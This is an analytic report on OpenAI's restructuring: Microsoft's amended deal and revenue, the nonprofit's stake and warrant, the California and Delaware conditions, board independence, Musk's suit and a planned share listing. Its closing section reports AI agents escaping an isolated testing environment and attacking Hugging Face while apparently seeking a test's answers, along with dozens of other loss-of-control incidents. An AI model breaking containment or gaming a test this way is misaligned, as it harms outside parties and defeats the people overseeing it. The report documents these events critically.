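| OpenAI's computing suppliers | Microsoft had right of first refusal | Free choice, plus $250 billion of Azure purchases | Microsoft is primary cloud partner |
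| API sales to developers | Azure only | Azure only, except for US national security customers | Any cloud |
| Microsoft's own work on AGI | Not with OpenAI's research | Yes, with compute thresholds if it uses OpenAI's technology | No change announced |

Under the February statement, stateless API requests still had to run on Azure, whoever sold the service. The amendment removed that requirement. Foley thought the amendment seemed to give Microsoft's official approval to what was already happening, because OpenAI had deals with Google and Amazon, but this understates the change for developers.

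Analysts at her firm, Directions on Microsoft, saw advantages for both companies. David Berry said Microsoft could now choose the best models from several suppliers and was reducing its exposure to OpenAI, while OpenAI would have to compete for cloud providers' interest. Wes Miller expected the amendment to ease regulators' concerns that Microsoft was locking customers in.

The AGI clause may survive in a much smaller form, affecting research but not revenue, although Willison and the technology news site The Verge concluded that it was dead. They are clearly right about the payments, and the amendment also removed the exclusivity that AGI would have ended. However, the companies did not mention the expert panel or the rights to research methods. If those October terms still apply, a verified declaration of AGI would end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods before the end of 2030.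 A declaration would also lift the compute thresholds on Microsoft's own AGI work.

### Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI

Microsoft first gave an annual figure for its revenue from OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Its *Form 10-K* (2026), an annual report to US regulators, shows $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026. OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of that period. The $24.1 billion combines cloud services and the revenue share without separating them, so the filing does not show how close OpenAI's payments are to the April cap.

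Much of the money pays for computing that Microsoft has to supply, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming*. The article cites a Bloomberg estimate that OpenAI provided about 70 percent of Microsoft's AI revenue. Bloomberg assumed that Microsoft's AI business had kept growing at its last reported rate and had brought in about $34 billion over the year. OpenAI provided about 7 percent of Microsoft's total revenue.

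Investors disagree about whether this dependence is a weakness. Ed Zitron, a writer critical of the AI industry, argued that much of Microsoft's AI revenue was OpenAI's payments for computing, and that Microsoft would have empty data centres if OpenAI failed. Jackson Ader, an analyst at KeyBanc, disagreed, saying he would view the revenue more favourably if it came from services sold to OpenAI than if it reflected Microsoft's own investment.

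The licence also has value beyond these revenue figures. In a memo to staff, Microsoft executive Jay Parikh told engineers to use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by default in the coding tool GitHub Copilot, writing that this would get more value from the company's spending. Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, but it allows this use through 2032.

The 10-K also shows that Microsoft's stake had fallen to about 25 percent by June 2026, as OpenAI raised more money after the recapitalization. Microsoft had committed $13.0 billion in total and had paid in $11.9 billion of it, less than the $13.75 billion that Ford and Ghaffary reported. It recorded a net gain of $6.5 billion on OpenAI over the year, after a $4.8 billion loss the year before.

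Most of that gain came from the recapitalization and brought in no cash. Microsoft calculates its profit or loss from the amount it would receive if OpenAI distributed its net assets at book value, because its rights in a liquidation differ from its percentage of ownership. The result is far below the market value of the shares. In June 2026 Microsoft's accounts listed all the investments in this accounting category, including OpenAI, at $12.0 billion, while the companies had announced a value of $135 billion for the OpenAI stake alone.

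Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI has continued to rise. It reached $10 billion in the three months to 30 September 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*. The average for the previous four quarters was about $6 billion. OpenAI now brings Microsoft more revenue than either its Xbox business or its search and advertising business.

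## The nonprofit's stake, the attorneys general's conditions and the objections

OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could also have challenged the plan in court. They agreed not to object only after OpenAI accepted a set of conditions in October 2025.

### Why two states had a say

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation that operates and holds charitable assets in California. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable trusts and protects their assets, and his authority extends to nonprofits from other states that do business in California.

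Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal. Her office says that she and Bonta prompted OpenAI's decision in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control.

The California Attorney General's Office published its conditions in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which it and OpenAI signed on 27 October. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and disputes go to San Francisco Superior Court. Attorney General Bonta's promise not to object depended on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information. Jennings issued a statement of no objection on 28 October.

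### What OpenAI agreed to

The two states secured almost identical conditions. The most important are:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them. These powers come from its Class N shares, a special class that only the nonprofit holds.
- The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or, with some exceptions, issue other shares that carry a vote on directors.
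- On safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the nonprofit. It can require safety measures or halt a model's release, even if the risk thresholds that apply would allow the release.
- The committee's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board. At least one other director had to do the same within a year.
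- Most of the PBC's directors must be independent, though the PBC's board decides who qualifies.
- The PBC must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.
- The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a reduction in its Class N rights. California also gets notice before either headquarters leaves the state.

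The notice period gives the attorneys general time to investigate or sue, but not a veto. If California's attorney general hires experts to review a change, the nonprofit pays for them.

The California agreement uses the word "sole" only for the power to appoint directors, although some law-firm summaries describe the power to remove them as exclusive. Not For Private Gain found that the PBC's certificate of incorporation also allows shareholders to remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months.

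That power would be hard to use against the nonprofit's wishes. If every share carries one vote and the nonprofit votes its 26 percent against a removal, holders of about 90 percent of the other shares would have to support it to reach two-thirds, which is impossible without Microsoft. Even if a removal succeeded, the nonprofit would choose the replacements. But this protection will weaken if new share issues keep reducing the nonprofit's percentage.

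### The 26 percent stake and the warrant

The nonprofit's 26 percent stake in the PBC was worth about $130 billion when the restructuring closed. Taylor (2025) announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit would initially commit $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", meaning technical work to reduce AI's risks.

In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that the nonprofit might receive about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain calculated that this was about 19 percent of OpenAI at its October 2024 valuation of $157 billion, or 9 percent at the $340 billion it was then seeking. The nonprofit therefore gained a larger share of the company during 2025, although part of the increase in its stake's dollar value came from OpenAI's rising valuation.

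The nonprofit also received a warrant, which gives it the right to obtain more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Such a rise requires average growth of about 16.6 percent a year and would make the nonprofit's original shares worth more than $1.3 trillion. Above the tenfold threshold, the number of additional shares would grow with the price.

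In exchange, the nonprofit gave up its claim to all profits above the investors' caps. According to figures Schizer gave at Musk's trial, holders other than the nonprofit had capped claims of about $269 billion by 2023. If those caps had stayed fixed and OpenAI had eventually paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received roughly $731 billion under the old structure, compared with $260 billion from a 26 percent stake.

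But the caps were to rise by 20 percent a year, and after 15 increases the other holders could have taken about $4.1 trillion first. The old claim would then have been worth more than the 26 percent stake only if OpenAI paid out over $5.6 trillion. These calculations leave out the warrant, any later dilution of the nonprofit's stake and the claims of investors who joined after 2023.

Outsiders can't make the comparison exact because OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant could bring or the full terms of the old caps. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company, because success with AGI could be worth trillions. OpenAI's answer relies partly on the warrant, which is the hardest part of the deal for outsiders to value.

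OpenAI also points out that independent financial advisers assisted the nonprofit's board, which approved the terms unanimously. Bonta relied on OpenAI's representation that the deal was financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. Jennings had Moelis's analysis, but her announcement included no valuation.

Later funding reduced the nonprofit's percentage but raised the value of its shares. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If investors received new shares for all of that money, the nonprofit's stake fell to 22.3 percent, worth about $190 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). Microsoft's stake shrank proportionally less than that, and if the nonprofit's stake shrank at the same rate as Microsoft's, it was about 24 percent in June.

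In March 2026 the nonprofit said it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year, or about half a percent of its stake. If it were a private foundation, US law would require it to spend about 5 percent. Spending quickly is harder because the nonprofit mostly holds shares in a company that is not yet publicly traded, but Not For Private Gain noted that Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026.

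### Whether the conditions protect the mission

In November 2025 Not For Private Gain compared the final structure with the December 2024 plan on eight points and called it "a substantial improvement". Its signatories gave most weight to the committee's power to halt releases and the rule that safety decisions must be based only on the mission, neither of which was in the earlier plan. They also welcomed the nonprofit's power over directors, its larger stake and the independent majority on the PBC's board.

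The group counted the attorneys general's continuing role as another gain. Under the December plan they would have had almost no authority over the company. They can now act if the nonprofit's directors fail to remove PBC directors who undermine the mission, or if the committee allows a dangerous release for commercial reasons. OpenAI must also report to them regularly, which it did not have to do before 2025.

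The attorneys general also made the PBC adopt OpenAI's charter, including its promise to assist a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the charter one of the key concessions. However, the promise is not in the certificate of incorporation. According to Not For Private Gain, it would have to be there to be legally binding.

The group still considered the outcome worse than the earlier structure, because the nonprofit no longer managed the whole business. The attorneys general obtained the mission-first clause that the group had asked for in May, but it covered only safety and security. The group said the mission and profit might also conflict in other decisions, such as those about lobbying.

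How much this limit matters depends on what counts as "safety and security". A broad reading could cover how OpenAI trains and tests its models, while a narrow one might cover little beyond their release. In a separate contract, the PBC promised the committee an "effective approval right" over its safety and security actions. OpenAI has published neither that contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's powers.

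After OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement, Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, told Fortune (2026) that it would be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if neither mission mentioned it. The charter partly addresses this concern by including long-term safety among its principles. But when directors apply the mission-only rule, they must consider the general mission of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, and they could disagree about how much caution that requires.

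Not For Private Gain also understood the warrant to require a tenfold rise in the share price within 15 years, and warned that this could bias the committee toward releasing models quickly. By OpenAI's description, only the price at the end of the period counts. An early surge would therefore earn the nonprofit nothing if the price later fell back below that level, and a model that caused a disaster could make the warrant worthless. A short delay to one release would matter little over 15 years.

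The nonprofit would still profit from very fast growth, an incentive the mission-only rule does not entirely remove. The rule forbids directors to consider shareholders' financial interests, but the nonprofit is itself a shareholder and spends its money on the mission, so a director could argue that making it richer also serves humanity.

### The nonprofit's control in practice

Weissman, of Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory". The overlap between the two boards best supports his objection. When the restructuring closed, seven of the nonprofit's eight directors also sat on the PBC's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. OpenAI defended the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance".

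Not For Private Gain argued that if those directors put the PBC first, the power to appoint and remove directors would be meaningless as a safeguard for the mission and would mainly protect the directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The attorneys general required annual training on the directors' separate duties, but the PBC's own chief compliance officer helps provide it.

They also required a second nonprofit-only director by 28 October 2026. OpenAI met that deadline on 9 September by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who led its alignment research until 2021. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join the Safety and Security Committee and attend the PBC's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the restructuring's first year, called the appointment the "bare minimum", because nine of the eleven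 directors still served on both boards.

Two directors cannot outvote nine, but Christiano has the expertise that Not For Private Gain had asked for, and he has openly criticised the industry. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within three years at 15 percent. He wrote that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but that he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices in particular.

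OpenAI's other appointments in 2026 did less to separate the boards. In July it added David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY to both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both men's companies are OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors then serving as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so the board may meet the independence condition on a narrow reading, but the PBC's directors judge their own independence.

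The best evidence against Weissman's view comes from Kolter, the committee's chair. He testified at Musk's trial in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that nobody at the company had resisted. The committee's power therefore has some practical effect. OpenAI has not disclosed which models were delayed, when or for how long, so it is unclear whether the committee has ever imposed a commercially costly decision.

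The nonprofit's resources for overseeing the PBC are also uncertain. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to this work, although it had hired people to make grants. The nonprofit also had no chief executive. Taylor testified that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The conditions do give the PBC's directors safety duties, but make the nonprofit's committee responsible for checking the PBC's work.

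The PBC's first annual report could answer some of these questions, but the PBC had not published it by early September 2026. The first anniversary of the restructuring is 28 October. The California agreement requires the report to "demonstrate its progress toward its mission" but does not list what the report must contain, so OpenAI could comply without describing the committee's decisions.

### Musk's lawsuit and the planned share listing

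Musk's lawsuit over whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose went to trial in federal court in Oakland in the spring of 2026. He lost on 18 May because he had brought his claims too late. The verdict did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its commitments or whether Microsoft had helped it do so.

OpenAI thus avoided liability without a ruling that its conduct was lawful. On appeal, Musk would have to overturn the finding about timing before a court could consider the merits.

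Three weeks after the verdict, it emerged that OpenAI had confidentially filed preliminary paperwork for a public share offering, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). OpenAI's chief financial officer told employees in August that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner.

A listing would not by itself end the nonprofit's control, which depends on its Class N shares rather than its percentage of the company. The nonprofit would have to approve any reduction in those shares' rights and notify the attorneys general 21 days in advance. New shares could still dilute its economic stake, and public shareholders might press directors harder for profits. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights will continue after a listing.

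### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models, for roughly two and a half days. The agents had escaped from a testing environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. They were apparently looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

Not For Private Gain cited the attack when it rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed testing three days later.

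These decisions suggest poor safety management but do not prove a breach of the rule, which applies to directors. OpenAI has not disclosed whether any director knew of the earlier warnings or weighed commercial interests against them. The committee's power to halt a release would not have prevented the attack, because the models were still in testing. Its broader approval right might have covered the tests, depending on the unpublished contract. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation.

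On 16 November California Attorney General Bonta sued the nonprofit and the PBC. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of obstructing his investigation. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, impose civil penalties and make the company surrender any profits from the alleged violations.

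OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit singled out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports.

Bonta brought the case under California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which apply to ordinary businesses as well as charities. A court could therefore rule on the case without deciding whether OpenAI had complied with the October 2025 conditions.
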